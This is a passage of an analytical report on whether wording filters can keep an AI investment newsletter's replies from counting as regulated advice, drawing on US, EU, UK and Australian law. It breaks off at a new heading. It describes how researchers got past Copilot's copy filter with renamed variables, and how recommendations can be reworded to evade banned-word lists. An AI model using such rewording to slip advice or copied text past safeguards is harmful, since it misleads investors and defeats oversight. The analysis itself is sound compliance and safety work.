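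Under the notice, a message is a recommendation if a customer could reasonably view it as a "call to action" or a suggestion to make a trade. This depends on the message's content, context and presentation. The more closely a message is tailored to one customer or a targeted group, the more likely it is to be a recommendation. It doesn't matter whether a person or a computer program starts the communication.

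The notice's examples are more helpful than its general test. A broker makes no recommendation when it offers a search tool that lets customers sort stocks by their own criteria, or sends news alerts that customers have set up for shares they own. It does make one when its tool uses a customer's age, finances and risk tolerance to produce a list of specific securities to buy or sell. The search tool and news alerts closely resemble Seeking Alpha's alerts, which a federal judge later held to be impersonal under a different statute.

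In another example, a broker mines data on a customer's finances or online activity, then sends her an unprompted suggestion to buy or sell something. This can be a recommendation even if she does not know that the broker has analysed her behaviour. An exchange-level filter has the same difficulty here as with the system that looks up a subscriber's retirement date and writes to her unasked.

Under the notice, a series of messages can also amount to a recommendation even if none of them would on its own. Suppose a customer receives an article on gold miners on Monday, an alert on Tuesday that one miner's shares have fallen, and a link on Wednesday to a page for buying them. A filter that judges each message separately might reasonably pass all three.

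FINRA has applied its existing rules to generative AI rather than writing new ones. In June 2024, it reminded firms in Regulatory Notice 24-09 that its rules are technology-neutral, and its guidance on communications makes firms responsible for what their chatbots write. Which rule applies depends partly on how many people receive the message. A written message to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a "retail communication", which a senior employee must generally approve before use. A message to 25 or fewer is "correspondence", which the firm must supervise but usually need not approve in advance. So a chatbot's reply to one customer tends to get less advance review than a mass mailing, although it is far more likely to be a recommendation.

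These tests apply to firms that already have a licence. They cannot make an unlicensed newsletter lawful, and a message that FINRA would not call a recommendation might still be investment advice under the Investment Advisers Act. But the tests show how a regulator has long dealt with software that tailors messages.

### The European test of a personal recommendation

In the EU, a business gives "investment advice" when it makes a personal recommendation to a client about a transaction in financial instruments, whether or not the client asked. Article 9 of Delegated Regulation 2017/565, part of the rules known as MiFID II, defines the term. In 2023 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, published a briefing for supervisors that updated guidance from 2010. The test comes down to five questions:

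1. Is the message a recommendation, or only information?
2. Does it concern a transaction in a particular financial instrument, such as buying, selling or holding a named share?
3. Does the sender present it as suitable for the recipient, or base it on the recipient's circumstances?
4. Does it go to anyone other than the public at large?
5. Is the recipient an investor or potential investor, or someone acting for one?

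If the answer to all five is yes, the message is investment advice. The third question has two parts. One is whether the sender presents an investment as suitable, which senders usually do in words, as in "this fund is right for you". A classifier could learn to recognise most such claims. The other is whether the sender considered the recipient's circumstances, which is much harder for a filter to judge because a sentence such as "this fund is worth buying" could be based on the recipient's tax return or on nothing.

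A recommendation that goes exclusively to the public is not personal, which protects ordinary financial journalism. According to the regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, a recommendation does not become public just because it is made over the internet. An email to a specific person can be investment advice even if the business communicates with everybody by email.

Question two makes the European definition narrower than the American one in one respect. The 60/40 sentence names no particular fund, so in the EU it would probably count as generic advice and fall outside the definition, even as a reply to the woman retiring in ten years. In the US, leaving out a fund's name gives much less protection, because the 1987 release also counts advice about categories of securities and gives mutual funds as one example.

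Under MiFID II, a private reply that identifies no particular instrument is unlikely to be a personal recommendation. A filter can use this, because software is fairly good at finding the names of funds and companies. But it has to check the subscriber's question as well as the reply. If she names a fund and asks whether it is right for her, the answer "yes, that would suit you well" may be investment advice even though it doesn't name the fund. A newsletter with American subscribers would gain little from checking for names.

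### UK law and the financial press

The UK kept the European definition after leaving the EU, but does not apply it to everyone. The Regulated Activities Order covers advice on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment, whether or not the advice is tailored. Since 2018, most firms authorised by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) give regulated advice only when they make a personal recommendation. The wider definition still applies to unauthorised businesses, so an unauthorised newsletter publisher that tells all its readers to buy a named share could be giving regulated advice.

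The AI-written newsletter would then need the UK's exclusion for periodicals and regularly updated news services. The exclusion applies only if the principal purpose of the publication, taken as a whole and including its advertisements, is not to give investment advice or to lead people to buy or sell investments. A general newspaper with a share-tipping column easily qualifies, and a tip sheet probably does not. The US Supreme Court rejected a rather similar test in *Lowe*, so the same newsletter might be free to publish in New York but need authorisation in London.

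The FCA's Perimeter Guidance Manual distinguishes advice, which involves an opinion or a recommended course of action, from information, which consists of facts and figures. But facts can become advice if the sender selects them in a way that tends to influence the reader's decision. In *Rubenstein v HSBC* (2011), an English judge similarly held that information can amount to advice when selecting it involves a value judgment. The manual also lists interactive software among the ways of giving advice.

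This is a problem for any filter that detects recommendations by their wording. Suppose a subscriber asks which fund to buy and the system replies with the name, charges and past returns of a single fund. Every statement may be factual, but the system chose that fund from thousands, and the subscriber will reasonably take the choice as the answer to her question.

### Targeted support

In April 2026 the UK introduced targeted support, a category between general information and individual advice. It lets an authorised firm make pension and investment suggestions that it has designed for a group of people with common characteristics. The FCA contrasts this with individual advice, which is often expensive. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for the FCA by one of its executive directors, reports that only about 9% of UK consumers receive traditional regulated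 advice.

A firm defines a group, prepares a suggestion for it, and then offers the suggestion to customers who fit. For example, it might suggest that people within ten years of retirement who keep all their savings in cash consider a certain diversified fund. The 57-year-old subscriber would belong to this group. She would receive the same suggestion as everyone else in it, and the firm would not have to examine the rest of her finances as a full adviser would.

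Firms previously had reason to avoid telling a customer what suits people like her, because that comes very close to a personal recommendation. The new category, targeted support, lets them do so under lighter rules than those for full advice. Only firms with the right permission can offer it, so it does not help an unlicensed publisher.

Software can still check targeted support much more easily than ordinary advice. The firm knows in advance what the groups are and what it may suggest to each, so a program can compare an outgoing suggestion with the approved text, and the customer's recorded details with the group's definition. This check becomes unreliable if a language model is allowed to rewrite the suggestion. For example, adding a sentence about how the fund would help this customer pay for her mother's care could turn a group suggestion into individual advice.

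### The FCA's position on general-purpose chatbots

The regulatory perimeter separates activities that need a financial regulator's authorisation from those that do not. In the UK, government and Parliament set the perimeter, and the FCA regularly reports on where it causes problems. General-purpose chatbots first appeared in that report in March 2026. The FCA wrote that people who use ChatGPT or Claude for help with financial decisions "aren't receiving regulated advice". They cannot take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service or claim from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which pays customers of failed firms. But a language model deployed specifically to give financial advice "likely falls within the perimeter".

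The FCA listed chatbots among "other issues outside our perimeter", not among the changes it wants the government to make. It said it aimed to help consumers understand what is and is not regulated.

The distinction depends on how a business deploys a model. The same model can be outside the perimeter when it powers an all-purpose assistant and inside it when a company uses it in a service called something like "Ask our pensions expert". The two could write identical answers to the same question, so even an exchange-level filter could not tell them apart without information about what each service was for. The AI newsletter looks much more like a purpose-built tool than a general assistant, because its operator clearly set it up to write about investments and answer subscribers' questions about them.

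### The Mills Review

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills to examine how AI could change consumer finance by 2030. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), published on 6 July, drew on a survey of more than 5,000 consumers, focus groups, and submissions from industry and consumer groups.

Mills concluded that the activity-based perimeter is broadly sound because it covers regulated activities whatever the technology. But chatbots can now influence people's decisions without clearly carrying on any of those activities. To show where the rules become hard to apply, the review uses the same five user roles as Feng and colleagues' paper on levels of autonomy.

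| User's role | What the AI does | Strain on the perimeter | Strain on the line between advice and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Serves as a tool | None | None |
| Collaborator | Works alongside the user | Increasing complexity | None |
| Consultant | Recommends, and the user decides | Emerging pressure | Increasing complexity |
| Approver | Prepares actions for the user to authorise | Pressure point | Pressure point |
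| Observer | Acts within set limits while the user monitors | Possible mismatch with the framework | Possible regulatory arbitrage |

The perimeter comes under pressure well before an AI system trades by itself, once the system makes a personalised recommendation and the user decides what to do. This happens when a subscriber asks the newsletter about her savings. The UK rules that hold named senior managers responsible for a firm's conduct come under pressure only in the last row. Those rules apply inside authorised firms, and more automation does not change who is responsible. A chatbot company outside the perimeter has no such managers for the FCA to question.

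Mills also reported that regulated firms complain they are not allowed to give the personalised support that chatbots give freely, because for them it would be regulated advice. Targeted support narrows the gap only a little, since its suggestions are for groups and a chatbot can tailor its answer to one person. The review expects the problem to grow as chatbot companies add subscription tiers, referral fees and paid placement. It had not seen technology companies trying to make financial services a core business. But a company that earns a fee when its chatbot sends a user to a fund provider has a much weaker claim to be offering a neutral tool.

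The review's first recommendation was that the FCA consider examining general-purpose models outside the perimeter within three to six months. The inquiry would cover how people use chatbots for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt. Lawyers would examine where guidance ends and advice begins in a conversation, when a general-purpose tool carries on a regulated activity "by way of business" (the condition that separates commercial activity from private help), and how the rules on financial promotions apply when an advertisement and a recommendation can be parts of the same exchange. The FCA could then amend its guidance, ask the government to change the perimeter, or change nothing.

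Mills also suggested lighter options. The Treasury can bring a specific activity under FCA rules without requiring everyone who does it to become fully authorised, and the review proposed preparing such tools in case evidence of harm appears. Jonathan Herbst of the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright said the review was not proposing "an immediate crackdown on Big Tech", according to International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*. Greg Davies of Oxford Risk, a behavioural finance company, argued that a "plausible-sounding chatbot" will not close the advice gap and that firms will need suitability logic that others can audit.

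### Are chatbots already giving regulated advice?

Some critics think existing law may already cover general-purpose chatbots. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Fatchett argues that the FCA's conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny". He tested it by asking several widely available models for discrete pieces of financial advice, but he acknowledges "genuine legal complications".

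Much in the statutory language supports the objection. The UK regime regulates activities, and the FCA can regulate them whether the business is a bank, a technology company or, in Mills's example, a dentist. Neither the definition of a personal recommendation nor the wider definition of advice depends on what the adviser's software was designed to do. If a chatbot asks about a user's age, income and debts and then tells her to buy a particular fund, the message appears to have every feature of a personal recommendation. The FCA answers that such tools "aren't set up to help consumers with financial advice", but that describes the product in general, and it is not obvious why it should settle the status of an individual message.

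The FCA could reasonably reply that the law regulates a person who carries on an activity by way of business. It is debatable whether a company that supplies an all-purpose assistant is in the business of advising on investments just because some users ask about them, or whether it gives the advice at all when no employee chose the subject or saw the answer. However, the company trained the model, takes the subscription money and could make the chatbot refuse. Mills listed the business test among the matters for the proposed review, which suggests that the law behind the FCA's published position is unsettled.

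The FCA's view does not bind the courts, and carrying on a regulated activity in the UK without authorisation or an exemption is a criminal offence. The treatment of ChatGPT should therefore give little reassurance to the operator of a specialised newsletter, whose position is weaker on the one fact the FCA relies on. A court could also reject the FCA's more generous treatment of general-purpose tools.

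### What users believe, and the request for disclaimers

The FCA's policy depends on consumers knowing what is regulated, and two surveys from 2026 suggest that many do not. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports a survey of 666 people in the UK aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. The FCA ran the survey on 24 July through Attest, an online research platform. Of the respondents, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, 32% wrongly expected compensation or help from the Ombudsman if AI advice went wrong, and 38% thought it was fine to base an investment decision solely on an AI tool's output.

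Of the same people surveyed, 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information and 86% understood the need to check its sources. Their mistake was mostly about legal protection. This is easy to get wrong because nothing in a chatbot's answer shows whether regulatory protections apply to it.

The other survey, which was larger and broader, questioned 5,026 users of retail financial services in April and gave them a scenario in which a general-purpose AI tool advised on investment options. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reported that only 40% correctly answered that there was no formal route for recourse. Some of the remaining 60% may have been unsure rather than convinced that they were protected.

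Some press coverage has mixed up the two results. *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026) puts the share of young investors who think chatbots are regulated at 40%, while the FCA's own page gives 44%. The surveys asked different people different questions, so neither figure confirms the other. The smaller one also doesn't cover older savers, who often have more money at stake.

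Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave the speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* on 19 October 2026 (Rusu, 2026). She said that AI can widen access to financial information but can also "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity", as Grice reported. She asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" about the limits of the financial information and advice their models generate. The FCA set no deadline, according to EconoTimes, and it regards these companies as outside its remit.

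A lexical filter can easily check for a disclaimer, as it can for the CFTC's set warning. A disclaimer might also correct the mistaken belief that many respondents held, if people read it. That wouldn't settle whether it changes the legal character of the message. Rusu's request assumed that general-purpose tools are outside the regulatory perimeter and that users should know this. She did not suggest that a purpose-built service could use a disclaimer to avoid regulation.

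The FCA has shown little interest in changing the perimeter. Rusu said the FCA's answer was "not simply to expand our remit" and that it wanted to clarify the existing boundary, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026). Three days later, its head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, said the regulator would not advocate a change in the law on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). This position is compatible with the view in the Mills Review that guidance could provide early clarity without legislation.

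By October the FCA was working on six of the review's seven recommendations as part of its existing programme, but it is unclear whether the proposed inquiry into general-purpose models has begun. Six months from the review's publication would be early January 2027. The FCA has continued to address the firms it does regulate, and in November it issued a statement on its expectations for AI agents, warning that firms must communicate transparently (O’Hanlon, 2026, *FCA emphasises ‘consumer transparency’ in AI expectations*).

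## Can rules about wording keep a message from being advice?

Rules about wording can't reliably keep a message from being advice, because a writer can usually make the same recommendation in words the rules don't cover. Software can enforce such rules perfectly, so better enforcement would not help. In a similar case involving human speech, Australia's highest court held in 2021 that bank staff had given personal advice by telephone even though they opened with a disclaimer. Wording rules work much better when the law requires a warning, because a filter can ensure that every message contains one.

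### Blocklists, patterns and required phrases

The simplest lexical filter blocks any draft that contains a word on a list. A search for the letters "buy" also blocks an article about share buybacks, while a search for the whole word misses "buying" and "bought". A pattern can cover a family of strings, such as every form of the verb "buy", or "you" followed within three words by "should". A required-phrase rule checks for a set sentence and, if it is missing, blocks the draft or adds the sentence.

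A blocklist can catch nearly all the material on a subject that has its own vocabulary. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a list of 6,178 terms for finding material on biological threats in a model's training data. In two tests, the list caught 98% of the documents it was supposed to catch. But only 58% of the documents it flagged in one test, and 44% in the other, should have been flagged.

That list relied on terms such as "phlebovirus", which rarely appear outside biology. Investment advice has no comparable vocabulary to set it apart from a newsletter article.

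### Making a banned word impossible

An operator can also apply a wording rule while the model is writing. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Constrained decoding changes those probabilities so that a forbidden string cannot appear.

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a ban on the token "bad". Training a model on texts without the word makes "bad" rarer but not impossible, because standard training never reduces a token's probability to exactly zero. Setting the probability to zero at every step enforces the ban but can distort the text. For instance, a model that has written "the results were not" and was about to add "bad" might add "good" instead, which reverses the meaning.

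Kim and colleagues' method checks complete drafts. The program draws a draft, tests it against the rule, and repeats this until a draft passes. Let a(y) be the probability that the model writes text y, and let b(y) be 1 if the text obeys the rule and 0 if it doesn't. If the drafts come straight from the original model, the accepted texts have the probabilities

g(y) = a(y) × b(y) / Z

where Z is the share of drafts that obey the rule. Every accepted text complies, and the compliant texts keep the same probabilities relative to one another. The program needs 1/Z drafts on average for each text it releases.

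Generating drafts until one passes a check can take many attempts. When Kim and colleagues required a small model to include "amazing" in a text of 30 tokens, only about one draft in 435 did. They then trained a version of the model to approximate the accepted texts and checked its drafts in the same way. About 42% passed, so the program needed two or three drafts instead of hundreds, and the results stayed close to the ideal distribution, which is that of the original model's accepted texts. The final check is still necessary. The researchers proved, under a standard assumption in computer science, that for some rules no efficient model that writes token by token can match the ideal distribution exactly.

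An operator can therefore block every reply that contains "buy", "recommend" or "you should". But the method changes the model's behaviour as little as the rule allows, which tends to preserve the recommendation. Suppose the system drafts 100 replies to the subscriber who keeps her savings in cash. Ninety recommend certain funds using a listed word, eight recommend them without one, and two decline to answer. The filter rejects the 90. Eight of the ten that pass still recommend the funds, so 80% of the replies she could receive are recommendations.

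The guarantee is also only as good as the rule. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues required stories with unhappy openings to end with a sentence that a sentiment program scored above 0.98 for positivity. Every accepted story met the threshold, but the program could have given a high score to a sentence that wasn't positive. The researchers acknowledge that the method can still produce undesirable text if a check doesn't accurately measure the real requirement.

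### The same recommendation without the listed words

Suppose the 57-year-old subscriber mentions that she has $200,000 in cash, and the system drafts this reply: "I recommend a 60/40 mix. You should buy a stock index fund with $120,000 and a bond fund with the rest." A filter that bans "buy", "recommend" and "you should" blocks it. All of these versions would pass:

- "Most of our readers who are ten years from retirement hold about 60% in a stock index fund and 40% in a bond fund."
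- "A 60/40 split of $200,000 is $120,000 in a stock index fund and $80,000 in a bond fund."
- "Age 57, retiring at 67: stock index fund 60%, bond fund 40%."

The first reply describes what other people do, the second is arithmetic, and the third has no verb. But she asked what to do with her savings, and each reply points her to the same funds in the same proportions.

The operator could add phrases to the list. Banning "most of our readers" would block the first version, but the model could write "people at your stage usually" instead. Banning "60/40" and "stock index fund" would be more effective but would also block Monday's article on saving for retirement. Even the original list blocks harmless sentences such as "The company plans to buy a rival" and "You should file your tax return by April 15".

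### Filters that stop exact copies

Researchers have measured a similar weakness in filters against copying. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, which can expose private information or infringe copyright. One defence is to block any output that matches the data. GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, offered an optional filter that blocked suggestions sharing roughly 150 characters with a training example.

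In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) got around Copilot's filter with small changes to their prompts. When they gave Copilot the start of a well-known function from the video game Quake, the filter stopped it from completing the code. After they translated some variable names into French, Copilot completed the function with French names, and the filter let it through. In other cases they gave Copilot an unaltered passage, and the filter let the output through because it differed from the original in capitalization, spacing or a few characters.

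GitHub had not published the details of its filter, so Ippolito and colleagues built their own, called MemFree. They indexed every string of ten tokens that occurred at least ten times in an 825-gigabyte collection of training text, and prevented the model from completing any of them. MemFree always blocked listed strings and could also block an unlisted one by accident. It greatly reduced copying, but some of the output was still so close to the original that a person would have considered it copied, because changing about one token in ten was enough to pass the filter. Nobody had instructed the model to evade the filter. When MemFree removed a token that would have completed a listed string, the model continued with another likely one, such as a synonym or a different punctuation mark.

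The researchers also looked for near-copies in text from models without a filter. When they counted these as well as exact copies, they found up to twice as many memorised passages. They cautioned that their similarity score could overcount or undercount such passages.

Later work has found the same problem. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (2024) tested MemFree with strings of 6, 12 and 24 tokens, and found it ineffective against near-duplicates at every length. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues could extract 1.42% of a set of Wikipedia passages from one model when they required an exact match, and 2.57% when they allowed small changes. They estimated that in some cases the model had no chance of producing the exact passage but a more than 85% chance of producing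 a close variant. A filter that looked only for the complete original would never block those variants.

Copyright law does not require an exact match either, since a near-verbatim copy can infringe (*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, 2026). *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that, after corrective training, rarely produced long copied passages but still wrote text very similar to the original in voice, characters or plot.

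Copyright is still an easier case than investment advice, because the filter has an original to compare with the output. Rewriting may also solve the legal problem when the objection is to copied wording. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) presents a tool that finds long quotations and has a model paraphrase each one "while preserving its meaning". If the same tool were applied to the subscriber's reply, it would remove the listed words and keep the recommendation.

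### Westpac's telephone calls

The best legal test of wording controls on human speech is the High Court of Australia's *Westpac Securities Administration Ltd v Australian Securities and Investments Commission* (2021). Two companies in the Westpac banking group ran funds for superannuation, Australia's retirement savings system. They campaigned to get members to move savings held with other providers into their Westpac accounts, and brought in almost A$650 million between January 2013 and September 2016. Their licences let them give general advice about superannuation but not personal advice.

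Under section 766B(3) of Australia's Corporations Act, advice is personal if the provider has considered "one or more of the person's objectives, financial situation and needs", or if "a reasonable person might expect the provider to have considered" any of these. The definition covers advice sent electronically. It also covers advice about a class of financial products, so leaving out a fund's name would help an AI newsletter less in Australia than in the EU.

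The case concerned calls to 14 members. *High Court finds for ASIC in case about personal financial advice*, a post on the barristers' blog CommBar Matters, describes the calls as scripted. The judges noted that the calls varied, and relied mainly on two calls to one member. The caller began with a disclaimer that everything discussed would be "general in nature" and would not take the member's personal financial needs into account, then asked what the member saw as the main benefits of combining the accounts.

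The member mentioned lower fees and easier management. The caller replied that these were "the two main reasons our clients do like to bring their supers together". The judges called this technique "social proofing" because it reassures a person that others think the same way. The caller then offered to arrange the transfer during the call.

A filter with the newsletter's three banned expressions, "buy", "recommend" and "you should", would have passed every line that the judges quoted from this conversation. The trial judge still found that the callers had impliedly recommended the transfer, and Westpac accepted this. The rewritten reply about what "most of our readers" hold uses much the same technique as Westpac's callers.

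### Why the disclaimer made no difference

Both sides agreed that the callers had not considered the members' circumstances, so the case depended on whether a reasonable person might have expected them to. The trial judge decided that the advice was general because of the disclaimer, because the advice was free, and because the callers seemed to know little about the members' finances. An appeal court disagreed, and the High Court unanimously upheld the appeal court's decision.

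Four of the five judges wrote jointly that the disclaimer was "not apt to alter" the character of the recommendation or what a member would expect of it. Each call was a personal communication about the member's own retirement savings. Immediately after the disclaimer, the caller asked about the member's goals and then presented the transfer as a way to achieve them. A member could reasonably conclude that the caller had taken those goals into account, despite the disclaimer.

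Justice Gordon, who wrote separately, gave the disclaimer a little more weight. She held that its significance depended on all the circumstances. The callers had given it only once, had gone on to ask about personal objectives, and had not encouraged members to get personal advice before deciding. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the regulator that brought the case, drew on this in *Findings from consumer research on 'general advice' label* (2021), where it told firms that one warning at the start of a conversation may not be enough. A filter could easily add a warning to every message, which might help in a borderline case. It would probably not be enough for a system that asks a subscriber for her age and savings and then recommends a portfolio.

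Westpac also argued that the members' objectives were too generic to be personal, since almost everyone wants lower fees. The joint judgment rejected this because an objective that most people share is still the client's own, and advice can be personal even if it would suit almost everyone in her position. Allowing only bland replies may therefore not keep an operator within the law. "Keep your costs low and spread your money across a diversified fund" would suit many people, but under this reasoning it could be personal advice if the system sends it to a woman who has just described her savings.

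The callers' ignorance of clients' circumstances didn't help Westpac either. The definition requires consideration of only "one or more" of those circumstances, so advice can be personal even if the adviser knows very little about the client. Justice Gordon also emphasised the word "might", which requires only a reasonable possibility, not a probability.

A disclaimer would help even less if the system does consider the subscriber's circumstances. If it uses her retirement date to write the reply, the first part of the definition applies regardless of what she expects, and a disclaimer that the reply ignores her circumstances is false. A lexical filter can check whether the disclaimer is present, but not whether it is true.

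### How far the case applies to an AI newsletter

The decision interprets an Australian statute and does not bind courts in the United States or Europe. The test in *Lowe* depends on the dealings between publisher and subscriber, not on what a reader might expect, so a disclaimer seems unlikely to make much difference for a newsletter that answers subscribers personally. Under the European definition, a disclaimer could affect whether the sender presents an investment as suitable, but not whether the recommendation is based on the recipient's circumstances.

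Westpac was also the trustee of the retirement savings of the people it called, and had a legal duty to act in their best interests. Justice Gordon considered this relevant to what those people might expect. A newsletter publisher normally has no such duty. Justice Gordon also declined to compare the calls with advice about traded securities, which has some rules of its own. An Australian court could therefore treat a written reply about index funds differently.

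Westpac's callers spoke to members live, sounded helpful and offered to act immediately. The newsletter's subscriber can reread a written reply, including its disclaimer, before she does anything. But she also volunteers her circumstances and asks directly what to do, while Westpac's callers had to draw out the members' goals, so she arguably has more reason to expect that the reply takes her circumstances into account.

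### Warnings that a filter can enforce

A business may have to give a warning even if the warning doesn't change whether its advice is personal. Section 949A of the same Act (AustLII, *Corporations Act 2001*, 2001) requires a licensed business that gives general advice to a retail client to warn her that the advice does not take account of her objectives, financial situation or needs, and that she should consider whether it is appropriate for her. If the advice is about acquiring a particular product, the business must generally also tell her to read the product's disclosure document. The warning must accompany the advice and use the same medium, and failing to give it is an offence.

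A lexical filter can fully enforce this duty. The section specifies what the warning must convey and leaves the exact wording to the business, so the operator can write one paragraph with all the required content and block any message that lacks it. As with the CFTC's caution about simulated results, the operator can add the warning to every message instead of working out which ones need it.

Australia allows a shorter warning for spoken advice. Under the exemption that applied to Westpac, as the High Court of Australia described it, callers only had to say that the advice was general and might not be appropriate for the client. ASIC (2025) has continued relief for spoken advice until October 2030.

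ASIC did not claim that Westpac had broken the warning rule. The callers could therefore give the required warning and, in the same conversation, give personal advice that their employer had no authority to give. An AI newsletter could do the same even if its filter worked perfectly.

### Do warnings inform readers?

Even if a warning doesn't change the legal status of a message, it may help the reader, though the evidence for this is rather weak. For ASIC's *Financial advice* (2019), a research company surveyed 2,545 Australian adults, who read a scenario in which a bank employee gives the general advice warning by telephone and then suggests a term deposit for a A$35,000 inheritance. Only 53% recognised this as general advice. Although the employee had warned that the advice would not take the customer's circumstances into account, 38% thought the employee had a duty to consider them.

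In interviews and group discussions, the researchers found that people might miss the warning, trust the adviser not to recommend anything harmful, or dismiss the warning as a way for companies to "cover themselves". Many survey participants misunderstood the warning, but because all of them read a version that included it, the survey could not measure how many more would have been mistaken without it.

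A later survey of 3,642 people, commissioned by ASIC, did make that comparison. It tested 15 options for labelling general advice, including no label. The labels had no measurable effect on people's understanding compared with having none. However, the survey tested short labels, and the full warning in section 949A might do better. The researchers also suggested making the warning clearer, for example by contrasting general with personal advice and stating outright that the provider does not have to act in the client's best interests. A filter could require those sentences just as easily.

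Research on chatbots is not much more encouraging. A review of studies about AI advisers run by organisations such as banks and hospitals found that warnings about errors had weak and mixed effects, according to TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026). Most of the studies measured whether people relied on the AI, and few measured whether they checked its answers. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that a warning can increase trust, because readers may take "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty.

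*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of people who chose the better one fell by almost 30 percentage points. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's tool and disclosed the bank's interest. Such a disclosure is different from a warning that advice is general, but a filter could add either to a message.

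ASIC's research also found that people were more likely to think advice was tailored to them if they received it one to one, already had some relationship with the adviser, had asked what would be best for them, or had given some personal details. All four apply to the subscriber who writes to the newsletter about her savings, so she may well believe the reply is tailored to her even if it ends with a warning.

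## How much can a filter know if it reads only the text?

An output-only filter can often identify what a message means and still be unable to tell whether it is advice. A word list would miss a reply about what "most of our readers" hold, but a filter that interpreted language as well as a securities lawyer would probably recognise it as a recommendation. Even the lawyer, though, could not classify the 60/40 sentence without knowing who received it and why. An output-only filter can at best treat such a sentence as whatever it usually is, and it will be wrong the rest of the time.

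### Texts that change status with their context

Under NASD Regulation's *Notice to Members 01-23* (2001), which deals with brokers' online messages, a broker who sends a research report at a customer's request may have no duty to check that the investment suits her. That duty may apply if the broker sends the same report and recommends that she act on it. The broker can make the recommendation by telephone, so a filter that reads every written word could still miss it.

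ESMA's *Supervisory briefing on understanding the definition of advice under MiFID II* (2023) uses the example of a "funds of the month" list. The list would not normally be investment advice on a public website, but it could be if a firm sent it to individual clients. The FCA's *PERG 8.30A Pre-purchase questioning (including decision trees)* makes a similar distinction for opinions about risk. An analysis of a fund's risk may not be advice in a technical publication, but it probably is if a firm uses its own risk ratings to show customers the funds that match their chosen level of risk.

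### Deriving the error floor

Let x be the text of a message and k its context, meaning the recipient, the request, the history and the relationship between sender and recipient. Whether the message is advice depends on both x and k, but an output-only filter receives only x. The probability that a message with text x is advice, P(advice | x), is the share of such messages that are advice across all the contexts in which the system sends them.

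1. If the filter passes x, it is wrong whenever the message is advice. Its error rate on x is P(advice | x).
2. If the filter blocks x, it is wrong whenever the message is lawful. Its error rate on x is P(not advice | x).
3. If the filter blocks x at random some of the time, its error rate is a weighted average of those two numbers, which cannot be lower than the smaller one.
4. The lowest possible error rate on x is therefore min(P(advice | x), P(not advice | x)).

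Averaging over all texts, and counting each as often as the system sends it, gives the lowest error rate for the whole service:

error floor = average over x of min(P(advice | x), P(not advice | x))

Statisticians call this the Bayes error. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) describes it as "the minimal inevitable error of any classifier". The derivation does not depend on how the filter works. A larger model or more training data may improve the estimate of P(advice | x), but neither can show which of two identical messages is the advice.

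The minimum error rate depends on the service as well as the sentence. If a newsletter never replied to subscribers, the 60/40 sentence would always appear in an article, and a filter could pass it without error. If a service sent the sentence only in personal replies, a filter could block it without error. Errors are unavoidable when one service uses the same sentence in both articles and personal replies.

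### A worked example

Suppose the newsletter's system sends 100,000 messages and, within each group, the wording gives no further clue about which messages are advice. The figures below are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic.

| Kind of message | Messages | Advice | Lawful | Best decision | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure news | 60,000 | 0 | 60,000 | Pass | 0 |
| General statements like the 60/40 sentence | 10,000 | 3,000 | 7,000 | Pass | 3,000 misses |
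| Messages that refer to the reader's finances | 30,000 | 29,400 | 600 | Block | 600 wrongful blocks |
| Total | 100,000 | 32,400 | 67,600 | | 3,600 |

The system sends 30% of the general statements as personal replies, so a filter makes fewer errors by passing them all than by blocking them all. Of the messages that refer to the reader's finances, 98% are advice. The lawful 2% might be alerts like Seeking Alpha's, which mention a subscriber's portfolio but are available to everyone.

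The best output-only filter misclassifies only 3.6% of all messages (3,600), but it misses 9.3% of the advice messages (3,000 of 32,400). Every message it misses is a personal reply, which is what the operator wanted the filter to stop.

To catch every unlawful message, a filter has to block both the general statements and the messages about the reader's finances. It then blocks 7,600 of the 67,600 lawful messages (11.2%), including all 7,000 lawful general statements, such as the article on saving for retirement.

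The operator could also block half of the general statements at random, which would leave 1,500 misses and cause 4,100 wrongful blocks. For each miss avoided in this group, the filter blocks an average of two and a third lawful messages, so blocking the group makes sense only if a miss is more than two and a third times as bad as a wrongful block. An operator who risks prosecution for a miss might well consider it that much worse.

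A real filter would do worse than this, because it would also misjudge some texts whose status is clear from the words. But testing may not reveal the error floor. If the people who label the test messages read only the text, they have no reason to label the 60/40 sentence differently across messages. A filter could then agree with every label and still miss 3,000 personal replies once deployed.

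### How much context changes a judgment

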